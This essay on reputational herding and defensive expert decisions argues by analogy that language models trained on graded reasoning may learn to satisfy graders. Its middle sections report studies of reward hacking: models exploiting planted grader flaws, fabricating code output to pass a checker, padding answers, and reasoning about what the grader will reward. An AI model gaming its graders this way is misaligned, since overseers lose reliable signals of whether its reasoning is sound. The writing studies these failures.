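In 1,000 cases, 700 borrowers repay and 300 default. Analysts get signal B in 400 of these cases. Competent analysts get it in 150, and the borrower defaults in all of them. Other analysts get it in 250, of which 75 end in default and 175 in repayment. The borrower therefore defaults in 225 of the 400 cases with signal B, or 56%, so default is the better guess after that signal.

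Now suppose the evaluator expects honest reports and never learns what happened to the loans. Of the 400 reports of B, 150 come from competent analysts, so he gives an analyst who says B a 38% chance of being competent. Of the 600 reports of A, 350 come from competent analysts, so an analyst who says A gets 58%. These estimates are correct, because most borrowers repay and analysts who can see the truth therefore say A more often than analysts who are guessing. An analyst who wants to look competent will then say A whatever her signal is.

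But if the evaluator also sees the outcome, an analyst who gets signal B expects a better reputation from saying B than from saying A. Honest analysts are right in 750 cases, and 500 of those reports come from competent analysts, so the probability that an analyst is competent is two thirds after a correct report and zero after a wrong one, because competent analysts are never wrong. The expected reputation is therefore 0.5625 × 2/3 = 0.375 for saying B and 0.4375 × 2/3 ≈ 0.29 for saying A.

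| After signal B | Say B | Say A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 56% | 44% |
| Reputation if the evaluator sees only the report | 38% | 58% |
| Expected reputation if he also sees the outcome | 38% | 29% |

Seeing the outcome doesn't make honesty more rewarding than it was. It halves the reward for saying A.

An evaluator who sees only reports may eventually realise that everyone says A. He will then learn nothing from an A and rate every analyst at 50%, so saying A improves nobody's reputation. But if he would still take a B as a sign of guessing, no analyst wants to be the first to say B. Even an analyst who knew she was competent would still say A, because her B would look like anyone else's.

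### Copying the first expert

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents the best-known model of this kind. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Smart managers get informative signals, dumb ones get noise, and neither manager knows which kind he is. Employers see both decisions and how the investment turned out, yet the second manager may still ignore his own information and copy the first.

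In Scharfstein and Stein's explanation, smart managers tend to make the same mistakes because they look at the same facts and can all be misled by them, whereas dumb managers' errors are unrelated. Two managers who disagree are therefore more likely to be dumb, and a manager who is wrong along with others looks better than one who is wrong alone. Tetlock and Mellers give "they can't fire all of us" as the mutual fund managers' version of this reasoning.

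Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required these shared errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that it usually doesn't. The original result relied on an assumption that smart and dumb managers are equally likely to get a good signal:

z = αp + (1 − α)q

Here α is the prior probability that the investment will pay off. A smart manager gets a good signal with probability p if it will pay off and q if it won't, while a dumb manager gets one with probability z either way. For given p, q and z, only one value of α satisfies the equation, and in the symmetric case that value is one half. The first manager's good signal and the second's bad one then cancel out, so the second has no reason to prefer either choice unless agreeing in itself makes a manager look smart. At other values of α, the second manager can herd even if smart managers' errors are unrelated.

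Suppose the credit analysts' evaluator sees outcomes. The first analyst gets signal A and honestly reports it, which puts the chance of repayment at 87.5%. A second analyst, who has heard this report, gets signal B, which lowers the chance to 70%. She reports A, because A is still more likely to be right.

Suppose the loan earns the bank $1 million if the borrower repays and costs it $3 million otherwise. With a 70% chance of repayment, the bank would lose $200,000 on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2), so a banker who had both signals would refuse the loan. The analyst recommends it anyway, because her reputation depends on how often she is right, not on how much her mistakes cost. Letting the evaluator see outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee good advice.

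A more recent model, in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, also accounts for the expert's existing reputation. It predicts that experts with a high reputation will herd less, because they trust their own signals more and have less to fear from a bad outcome.

### The honest mechanic

In the herding models, experts want to look competent. In *Bad Reputation* (2003), Ely and Välimäki studied an expert who wants to look honest and found that this desire can destroy his business.

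Each customer's car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Customers know which repairs he did for earlier customers but not whether the cars needed them. A good mechanic wants what his customer wants, while a bad one replaces every engine. The customer's payoff is u from the right repair and −w from the wrong one, where w is larger than u. If she stays away, her payoff is zero.

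Suppose that u is $100, w is $200, and 1% of mechanics are bad. An honest mechanic replaces the engine half the time and a bad one always does, so each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After eight new engines in a row, the chance that he is bad is 72%. A customer then expects to lose money even if good mechanics are honest, so nobody will hire him again.

A good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, and the next car needs a new engine too. Replacing it would end his business. A tune-up would be the wrong repair, but it would prove that he isn't the kind of mechanic who replaces every engine. Wolitzky (2024) works out when he will do the tune-up in the lecture notes *Reputation in Markets*, assuming that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. He will do it only if he values the future at least (u + w) / (2u + w) as much as the present, where u is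 his payoff from a right repair and w is his loss from a wrong one. That fraction is three quarters if w is twice u.

The eighth customer can work out that a good mechanic will give her a tune-up and a bad one a new engine, whatever her car needs. She expects to lose $50 either way, so she stays away. Seven engines in a row are then enough to end the business, so after six a good mechanic has the same reason to do an unnecessary tune-up. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though there is a 99% chance that he is good.

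This result is much stronger than herding and needs more assumptions. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, found that two matter most. Customers must be free to stay away, and when they do, the mechanic can't show later customers what he would have done. Any behaviour that would attract customers must also sometimes look like a bad mechanic's behaviour, as replacing an engine does even when it is necessary. The result can fail if enough mechanics would do the right repair regardless of the effect on their business. It still holds if customers get imperfect information about how earlier repairs turned out.

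Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses are avoidable when all parties have long-run objectives. For instance, a taxi company that expects to use the same garage for years has a reason to keep hiring the mechanic to learn about him, while a motorist passing through doesn't.

### Seeing the choice and seeing the result

Bengt Holmström proved in 1979 that when an employer's problem is getting people to work hard, more information about them never hurts, as long as contracts can reward people according to what the employer observes. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) showed that more information can hurt when the employer relies on expert advice, depending on whether the employer sees what the expert did or how it turned out.

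His main example is a computer technician. A machine has either a hardware fault or a software fault, with equal probability. Half of all technicians are good. They always recognise a hardware fault, but when the fault is in the software, their diagnosis is no better than a coin flip. Bad technicians do no better than a coin flip with either kind of fault.

If the office manager sees only whether the machine works afterwards, the manager puts the chance that the technician is good at 60% after a success and 40% after a failure. So the technician does best by following his diagnosis, and he fixes the machine 62.5% of the time.

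Now suppose the manager also reads which repair the technician tried. If the fault was in the hardware, the chance that he is good is two thirds if he tried the hardware repair and zero if he tried the software repair. If the fault was in the software, the manager learns nothing from either choice, and the chance stays at one half. So trying the hardware repair never makes a technician look worse and sometimes makes him look better. Every technician will therefore always try it and fix half the machines, and the manager will learn nothing about who is good.

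Prat gives the exact condition for avoiding this. Call the two possible states 1 and 0, and let p be the prior chance of state 1. Let g₁ and g₀ be a good expert's chances of getting signal 1 in each state, b₁ and b₀ a bad expert's chances, and m₁ and m₀ the averages over all experts. When the employer sees both the action and its result, honest behaviour is possible if and only if

[p / (1 − p)] × [m₀ / m₁] ≤ (b₀ − g₀) / (g₁ − b₁) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − m₀) / (1 − m₁)].

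The fraction in the middle compares how much better good experts are at recognising state 0 with how much better they are at recognising state 1. The condition can fail when good experts are better mainly at recognising one of the two states. For the technician, with hardware faults as state 1, the left side is 2/3 and the middle is 0, so the condition fails. It would hold if good technicians mistook at most a quarter of software faults for hardware faults. For the credit analyst, the three parts are 0.78, 1 and 7, so the condition holds, and an evaluator who sees how loans turn out can safely read her reports too.

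Prat finds that when the condition holds, employers should look at the expert's action as well, because it helps them tell good experts from bad ones. Otherwise, they would do better to commit in advance to not looking. That commitment is hard to keep, because once the expert has acted, employers always want to know what he did.

The more likely the employer is to see the result, the more often she can look at the action without making experts conform. Prat concludes that organisations should avoid revealing decisions before their consequences are visible. He notes that more than thirty countries have open-government laws, all of which allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. Sweden, for example, releases working papers only once the government has carried out the decision.

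The evidence from finance is more indirect. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny found in 1992 that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professional investors watch pension funds closely and ask their managers to explain their strategies. Mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The result fits the idea that explaining a strategy encourages conventional investments, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

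### Managers and doctors who play safe

Artinger and colleagues asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one, and 17% said at least half were defensive.

These managers weren't a random sample of the organisation's roughly 20,000, because each level had to forward the invitation to the one below. The true figures could be higher, since some managers may have held the invitation back for fear of what their subordinates would report, and people tend to underreport embarrassing behaviour even in anonymous surveys. But the question counted any decision with "a defensive component", however small. It also relied on the managers' own view that the option they rejected was better, which nobody checked.

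The survey is stronger evidence that people knowingly choose second best than it is for any particular model. Of the managers' 298 usable examples, 35% were about avoiding conflict, 19% about giving in to superiors, and 13% about a lack of staff or other resources. One manager expected that keeping a senior colleague on the team would do serious damage, but kept him because moving him would have meant a confrontation. Sixteen months later, some of the team's services had stalled and people were leaving. The manager's motive was to avoid an unpleasant conversation, which isn't the same as trying to look competent.

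Managers whose teams tried to learn from failures rather than find someone to blame reported fewer defensive decisions (correlation −0.31). Less blame may lead to fewer defensive decisions, or managers who decide defensively may see their teams as more hostile than they are. Artinger and colleagues call for an experiment to find out which.

They also recommend rewarding managers for good process rather than results. Laboratory comparisons mostly favour this too, but the models suggest that the evaluator must be able to inspect the evidence behind a decision. An evaluator who sees only the final decision encourages people to play safe, because an analyst can then hide signal B by saying A.

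Estimates of what defensive decisions cost are still rough. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) values missed opportunities at one organisation at 10.8% of its annual revenue, and describes this as a first estimate.

Defensive medicine is the practice of ordering tests or treatments mainly to avoid blame or a lawsuit. In 2005, Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 American physicians, and 93% said they practised it, for instance by ordering scans, antibiotics or surgery that patients didn't need. Its cost is much less certain. In 2009, the company Jackson Healthcare estimated it at about 30% of US health spending, while in 2010 Mello and colleagues put it at 2–3%, or about $46 billion a year. A survey can show that the practice is common, but not how many scans doctors would have skipped if nobody could sue them.

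As with the credit analyst, visible results should give doctors good reason to be honest, but this reason is weaker when some results are much easier to see than others. A patient will probably find out if a doctor skips a scan and misses a tumour, but is less likely to recognise an unnecessary scan as a mistake, because the clear result comes as a relief. When evaluators mostly see one kind of mistake, experts have a reason to make the kind that is harder to see.

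### What the agency wants to hear

In the models, the evaluator has no opinions of his own about the right answer. Real evaluators often do, as in the simulated advertising meeting in *Do the Right Thing*. Participants from the account, research and creative departments of several agencies first privately judged 12 advertisements. They then saw consumer research on each one and predicted how much consumers would like it. Some expected to be held accountable for their predictions, and some received more informative research than others.

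Accountability made the account and research staff rely more on the research, and the creative staff rely on it less. Supervisors in account and research departments tend to favour numbers, while those in creative departments favour empathy and personal judgement, so both groups moved towards what their supervisors liked.

Both moves could have been improvements if account staff had been giving the research too little weight and creative staff too much. Otherwise, at least one group moved away from the best use of the evidence. Accountable people did sensibly rely more on their own judgement when the research was uninformative. But accountability also made people more confident in their predictions, regardless of how accurate they were, and departments that have each become surer of their own way of deciding will find it harder to agree.

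### When the safe choice is right

Choices often become conventional because they work. In the credit example, an analyst who always says A is right 70% of the time, while honest analysts are right 75% of the time on average. Always saying A lowers competent analysts' accuracy from 100% to 70%, but raises the guessers' accuracy from 50% to 70%. If fewer than 40% of analysts were competent, always saying A would be more accurate on average than honest reporting.

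An evaluator may also have good reason to distrust an unusual proposal. In a survey cited by Rasmusen (1992), 59% of respondents agreed that people who evaluate forecasts generally consider them optimistic and adjust for it, while 20% disagreed. If the forecasts really are too optimistic, a boss who doubts a manager's exciting new project is correcting an error, and a manager who drops the project may be right to do so.

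Some mistakes are also much worse than others. Tetlock and Mellers describe the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, in which an intelligence analyst who overestimated an enemy says that underestimating it would have been far more dangerous. This argument can be sound. A doctor who orders a scan for a tumour she thinks unlikely may be reasoning the same way, and her answer to a survey question about whether the scan was defensive may not distinguish concern for the patient from fear of a lawsuit.

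But what protects the expert doesn't always protect the people she works for. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis. A manager who thought an investment was overpriced but bought it because everyone else was buying protected himself from blame while exposing his company to a large loss.

The argument for convention is also weaker when an organisation consults several experts. If three credit analysts report their signals honestly and the bank follows the majority, it will be right 84% of the time, or 90% with five analysts. If the analysts all play safe, they will all say A, and the bank will be right 70% of the time, however many it hires.

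## The argument from accountable people to models trained on graded reasoning

In the reputation models, a credit analyst suppresses signal B because she wants to look competent. A language model could learn to do the same without wanting anything. Suppose a model writes the reports and its reward is the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the writer is competent. Reporting A gets a reward of 0.58 and reporting B gets 0.38, so training makes the model report A more often, regardless of what the borrower's file contains.

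The general argument that grading favours defensible reasoning over sound reasoning has four premises:

1. Graders score what they can see.
2. What they see tracks soundness imperfectly.
3. Training makes high-scoring traces more likely.
4. Some unsound traces score well and are easier to produce than sound ones.

If all four are true, training will make some kinds of unsound reasoning more common. Reasoning could still improve overall, because the same training can also make sound traces more common.

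### What graders see and what they miss

Graders can score only what they check, and some check very little. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors by automatic graders. One grader for logic puzzles checked only the predicted labels, and trained models learned to list labels instead of finding the rule behind them, in one case on up to 74% of the hard problems. Even the proof checker Lean can certify only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem.

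A process reward model receives every step of a solution, but its scores may not depend on everything it receives. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, gave two such models solutions with the question removed. Neither model then had the information needed to check whether a solution answered the question, yet on a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by only 0.07 for one model and 0.20 for the other.

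Graders' ability to recognise sound steps is easier to measure. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists results for five graders on a standard test.

| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
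| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

All five graders do better than chance, since guessing would give two figures that add up to 100%. But the first two accept most of the incorrect steps. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this partly to the training data. In the marks OpenAI collected, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, so a model trained to predict those marks learns to favor predicting that a step is correct.

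These graders are small or older models, and newer ones may catch more. But the models they grade are improving too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers a grader caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. Human graders have a similar problem. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation gets more expensive as traces get longer, and that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors in work at the limit of their expertise.

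Graders judge more than style. Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing a solution changed its average score by at most 0.02. Adding an unjustified assumption lowered the score by 0.78 with one grader but only 0.15 with the other. A convincing error is therefore one that a particular grader misses, and may depend little on how well the solution is written.

### Two rounds of selection

In an illustrative example, a grader accepts 90% of sound traces, 60% of polished unsound ones and 20% of plain unsound ones. Training then makes the model's next batch of traces match the mix that the grader accepted. In each round, every kind of trace changes its share as follows:

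new share = old share × acceptance rate / average acceptance rate

| | Sound | Polished but unsound | Plain unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, at the start | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| After one round | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| After two rounds | 66% | 29% | 4% |
| Hard task, at the start | 2% | 38% | 60% |
| After one round | 5% | 62% | 33% |
| After two rounds | 9% | 77% | 14% |

Selection more than doubles the share of sound traces on the easier task. But the share of unsound traces that are polished also rises, from 43% to 87%, and the grader would accept 55% of the remaining unsound traces, up from 37% at the start. On the hard task, although the share of sound traces also grows, most of the output is now polished but unsound. In both cases, selection improves the reasoning and makes the remaining errors more convincing.

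A developer who tested the grader only before training would therefore overestimate the share of unsound traces it catches afterwards, even though the grader hasn't changed.

The hard task looks better if training continues. Polished traces peak at 81% in the third round, and sound traces become the majority in the eighth, because the grader still accepts them most often. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, prove a more general result of this kind. They treat reinforcement learning as natural selection among ways of reasoning. If p is the share of wrong answers, then in the simplest version of their model it changes at the rate

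dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate, σ is the spread of the scores, and J is the grader's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. If J is positive, wrong answers die out eventually, and a poor grader only makes this take longer. Their experiments on writing Python programs, with deliberately corrupted rewards, showed the predicted switch from improvement to decline when J turned negative.

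This is a serious objection, since all five graders in the earlier table have a positive J, but it has limits. Developers may stop training after three rounds, when the share of polished traces peaks. If a model never produces a sound trace, selection cannot make sound traces more common. Graders may also be worse on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. If the grader in the example accepted only 51% of sound traces on the hard task, their share would rise to about 3% and then fall, because polished traces would do better than sound ones in every round.

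Most importantly, Rad and colleagues assume that a grader is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose instead that half of the polished traces on the easier task use a trick that the grader always accepts, and the grader accepts only 20% of the other half. At the start, the grader still accepts 37% of unsound traces and J is about 0.53. But traces with the trick gain on the sound ones in every round, outnumber them in the seventh and eventually replace them.

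Graders also select among finished attempts without any training, and then there are no later rounds to correct the result. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if a grader accepts every correct answer but also a share α of wrong ones, choosing from more and more attempts raises the chance of a correct choice only as far as

p / (p + (1 − p)α),

where p is now the share of attempts that are correct. With 2% correct and α at 36%, the limit is about 5%, however many attempts the model makes.

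### Which errors a model can learn

The least certain part of the argument is whether real training finds such tricks. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their checker was faultless except for an error they had added, which in some runs made it accept any response that contained a particular word.

The models initially got about 20% of the sums right. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy reached 85.6% with the faultless checker and 64.3% when the checker also accepted any response containing "Certainly". When the accepted word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%. With "Certainly", the model mostly put the word at the start and then did the sum properly, but with "python" it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output.

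Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common a habit is at the start and how well it goes with getting the right answer. They measure the second of these by the habit's conditional advantage:

C = (1/n) Σ A*(yᵢ)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the responses that show the habit, and A* is how much better each one scores with a perfect checker than the average response to the same problem. A habit with a negative C can ruin the model if it is common, but a rare one tends to disappear before it does any harm, because responses without it earn more rewards. Habits with a positive C tend to spread, but then nearly every response gets a reward and training does little to improve the model.

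So an unsound shortcut must appear fairly often before training can make it more common. This is more likely on hard tasks, where sound traces are rare. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that models able to tamper with their own checker are most likely to do so when honest work rarely earns a reward.

The evidence from graders with natural flaws is mixed. In one experiment in the survey, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept. But Zhang, in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), trained models on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through, and training did not make those wrong programs more common. Zhang points out that the tests still separated right programs from wrong ones on average, so Rad and colleagues would predict this result.

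A change after training doesn't prove that the model has adapted to its grader, either. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised one model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards raised the score.

### How a trained model differs from an accountable person

An accountable person changes her reasoning because she expects questions. Training changes a model after graders have scored its reasoning traces, so an unsound habit can become more common even if nothing in the model represents a grader. Warning people that they will have to justify a judgment doesn't help if they have already made it, but a model's score changes how it handles the next problem even though the score always comes after the reasoning.

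This difference is becoming less clear. OpenAI found that o3 and its newer models reasoned more about how tasks are graded or overseen over some of their training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that versions of several leading models reason during training about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. It calls a model a "reward-seeker" if it tries to satisfy the grader instead of doing what its designers intended. Such a model could adapt to an unfamiliar grader by guessing its preferences, as people do with strangers.

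People can also keep their thoughts private. Someone who moves towards her audience's view may return to her own when the audience leaves. But a model's trace may be part of how it reaches its answer, because each token it writes becomes input for later ones. If training removes a useful step because graders dislike it, the model may no longer be able to use it.

On the other hand, a model may reach an answer through computation that never appears in the trace and then write steps leading to it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares such a trace to a defence attorney's case, and argues that graders who reward plausible reasoning will get it whatever the model computed. Grading a trace could therefore damage the reasoning or only disguise it, and either is consistent with the four premises.

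Models also have no reputation to protect during training. A grader normally scores each trace separately and doesn't remember which model wrote it, so ordinary training has no close counterpart to the mechanic who withholds a needed engine replacement to protect his business. It has a counterpart to the credit analyst only if the score itself penalises reports of B.

Finally, training involves far more judgments than most people face. Simonson's students expected a single class discussion, whereas Egashira and colleagues scored 256 responses at every training step. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers planted eight biases in a grader. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Through training, models can thus come to exploit weaknesses that a person would be unlikely to discover in one interview.

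### Graders as audiences

People think more critically when they learn early that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. A fixed reward model is more like an audience with known views, because it keeps rewarding the same things. Varying the graders, or keeping some out of training, might work like an unknown audience.

People who don't know their audience try to think of objections, but a model that doesn't reason about its graders gets only their scores. Picking a grader at random each time therefore amounts to training the model on the average score, so any benefit would have a different cause than it does in people.

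Averaging across graders can still help. Suppose one grader always accepts the trick from the earlier example and another accepts it 20% of the time. Alternating between them gives the trick an average acceptance rate of 60%, so if both accept 90% of sound traces, the sound traces score higher. This requires graders with different weaknesses, which may be hard to find. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading models whose errors as judges were so similar that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

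Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, come closest to testing this comparison. They trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, with other models acting as judges and scoring its answers against written criteria. The model scored 0.307 on a medical test when trained on the average of two judges' scores, compared with 0.296 and 0.338 when trained on each judge alone. Its score rose to 0.347 when they ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most. Training with each of five judges alone gave results from 0.296 to 0.339, although the written criteria were the same.

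So the choice of judge affects how well the trained model performs, but the experiment doesn't show that the model had learned its judge's preferences. It provides even less evidence about unknown audiences, because the judges stayed the same throughout training. The gain over the best single judge was also small, and disagreement may simply have identified answers that were hard to score.

Researchers have tested some of the other conditions, though usually to improve training and not to compare models with people.

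| What helps people | Possible counterpart in training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An audience with unknown views | Varied or unseen graders | Partial: Liu and colleagues used fixed pairs |
| A well-informed audience | A more accurate grader | Tested: usually helps, but not reliably |
| An audience that cares about accuracy | Regular checks against the right answer | Tested on sums by Egashira and colleagues |
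| Questions about the process | Scores for steps or explanations | Tested, with mixed results |
| Early warning | Describing the grader before the model starts | No close test |
| A legitimate audience | None that is obvious | No close test |

Gupta and Joshi report a study in which judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a model worse, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. But in another study, a much more accurate answer checker added only 0.8 points to the trained model's performance.

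Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps was mostly enough when the flaw had only stopped the model from improving, but they needed it every second step when the flaw had ruined the model. Even then, the model usually kept the habit the flawed checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct work, which satisfied both checkers.

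Trying to please an audience that cares about something other than accuracy can make behaviour worse. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models optimised to win over simulated audiences showed more misaligned behaviour (conduct their developers would not want) on most of its tests.

### Is this only Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. It applies to the Heinz managers who moved shipments to earn their bonuses, and Tiwari and colleagues use it to explain why their models earned high scores for wrong solutions. A sceptic could therefore say the argument can be made without psychology.

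The sceptic is right about the four premises. We don't need experiments on people to see that training on a flawed score can reward the wrong thing. But Goodhart's law doesn't predict what the resulting errors will look like. The human experiments suggest that models will give safe middle answers, argue from irrelevant comparisons, and pad their reasoning with extra considerations.

Simonson's students expected middle options to attract less criticism, so a model whose graders mainly look for errors might avoid committing to an answer. One of Tiwari and colleagues' models went further and wrote only a sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no errors for graders to find, but unlike a middle option, it isn't a compromise between two answers.

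The decoy experiments suggest that a model might defend its method by showing that it beats an obviously worse one, without comparing it with the real alternative. Researchers could test this by adding decoys to problems and comparing a model trained on graded explanations with an otherwise identical one trained only on final answers.

The evidence so far is strongest for padding. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, about 4% of the untrained model's medical answers reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with 97% after training with one of the judges. With another judge, adding a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the test score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. Much of the extra text therefore seems to have been unnecessary.

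But a long answer isn't necessarily diluted. The judges' criteria could include completeness, which would justify writing more. Length alone can't show whether the extra material weakened the conclusion.

The kind of error also depends on how graders combine scores. If a grader multiplies the scores for separate steps, six steps at 0.95 earn 0.74 and ten earn 0.60, so padding lowers the total. If a grader instead gives credit for every relevant point, padding raises the total. This fits the explanation of dilution in people, who include extra facts partly because someone might ask why they left them out.

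The human experiments are a poor guide when a grader's weaknesses differ from a person's. Gupta and Joshi mention judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon, which a marketing class would have rejected from one of Simonson's students. The predictions are more plausible for human graders and for reward models trained on human grades, which may reflect the same preferences.

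## Decoy effects and justification cues in language models' own choices

If training on human judgments teaches language models to prefer defensible options, decoys should sway models with this training more than models without it. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction since 2023, with mixed results.

A model usually goes through several training stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of instructions and good responses. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers.

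### Before and after tuning

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared models at these stages. The models chose between two frying pans, phones, cars or properties with different prices and quality ratings, sometimes with a decoy added. The researchers used every order of the options and scored each model by the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it.

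| Model | Last stage of training | Dearer option as target | Cheaper option as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Pretraining | −15 points | −17 points |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction tuning | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | Human feedback | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | Pretraining | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral | Pretraining | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instruction tuning | +24 | −3 |

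I think Itzhak and colleagues overstate the decoy evidence when they conclude that tuning strengthens the bias. GPT-3 almost always chose the last option. A model that always did so would pick the target in half of the orders with two options and a third with three, for a score of about −17. A model with fixed preferences would score 0. Much of the rise from GPT-3 to DaVinci-003 could therefore come from learning to choose by the options' content instead of their position.

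Only a positive score violates regularity, and each of the three most heavily tuned models has a positive score for one target but not the other. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product nearly every time even without a decoy, so adding one couldn't raise that share. It sometimes switched to the decoy, which was even more expensive. GPT-4 scored 38 points with the more expensive target and 5 with the cheaper one, but OpenAI never released its pretrained version for comparison.

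Tuning had a clearer effect on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For instance, "all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" has a believable conclusion but is invalid. The researchers measured how much more often models judged an argument correctly when the conclusion's believability matched the argument's validity than when the argument concerned invented objects. The difference was between −3 and 5 points for pretrained models and between 19 and 65 for tuned ones. This result is more relevant to the worry that AI reasoning is shaped to please graders, because a believable conclusion makes a bad argument easier to defend. But Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct, which had only instruction tuning, also showed the increase, so it doesn't require rewards based on human preferences.

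### One candidate too many

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing job, one candidate had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and another had 6 and 3. The prompt described the two skills as equally important. A third candidate, the decoy, had 2 and 5, so the first candidate beat it on both skills and the second on only one.

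Adding the decoy raised the target's share for every job with GPT-3.5 and for every job except mechanical engineer with GPT-4. When the decoy had the same degree as the target, the target's share rose for that job too. These results use the strict measure, which counts only the target's gain over its share in the original pair. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect.

A long warning about decoys that included an example did not significantly reduce the average effect. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist but slightly increased it for other jobs. A comparison across six jobs could easily miss a moderate benefit.

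The models had to answer with a single letter, so they wrote no reasons, unlike Simonson's supermarket shopper, who persuaded himself to choose the dominating option. A written argument therefore did not produce the decoy effect here, although the models may have made the same comparison internally.

Asking for reasons doesn't remove the effects either. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found attraction and compromise effects in several GPT models, along with a repulsion effect, in which a decoy makes the models less likely to choose the option it resembles. The models remained sensitive to the other options when asked for suggestions or for pros and cons. Of these studies, this one comes closest to an accountability experiment, but listing pros and cons differs from expecting someone to question the list.

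Decoys may also affect graders. *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) compared how models and people judge the credibility of medical information, and found the decoy effect more widespread among the models.

### Shopping on someone's behalf

An AI agent can use software for its user, for example by clicking through an online shop. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) cites Bösch (2025) as showing that decoys systematically influence what such agents buy. So the effect isn't limited to questions with two or three lines of numbers.

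In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of real products. They varied which product the model saw first and added messages such as "This product is a best seller!" to some pages. For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each from the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for people and four of the models.

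| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Seen first | Persuasive message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | −9.2 | 37.2 |
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 11.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 88.8 | 0.5 |

Preferring better-rated or cheaper products is hardly irrational, although Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased. When two products had equal ratings, Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper one by 93 points, which many customers would want. GPT-4.1 Nano's preference for whatever it saw first is a much clearer error and would be hard to defend.

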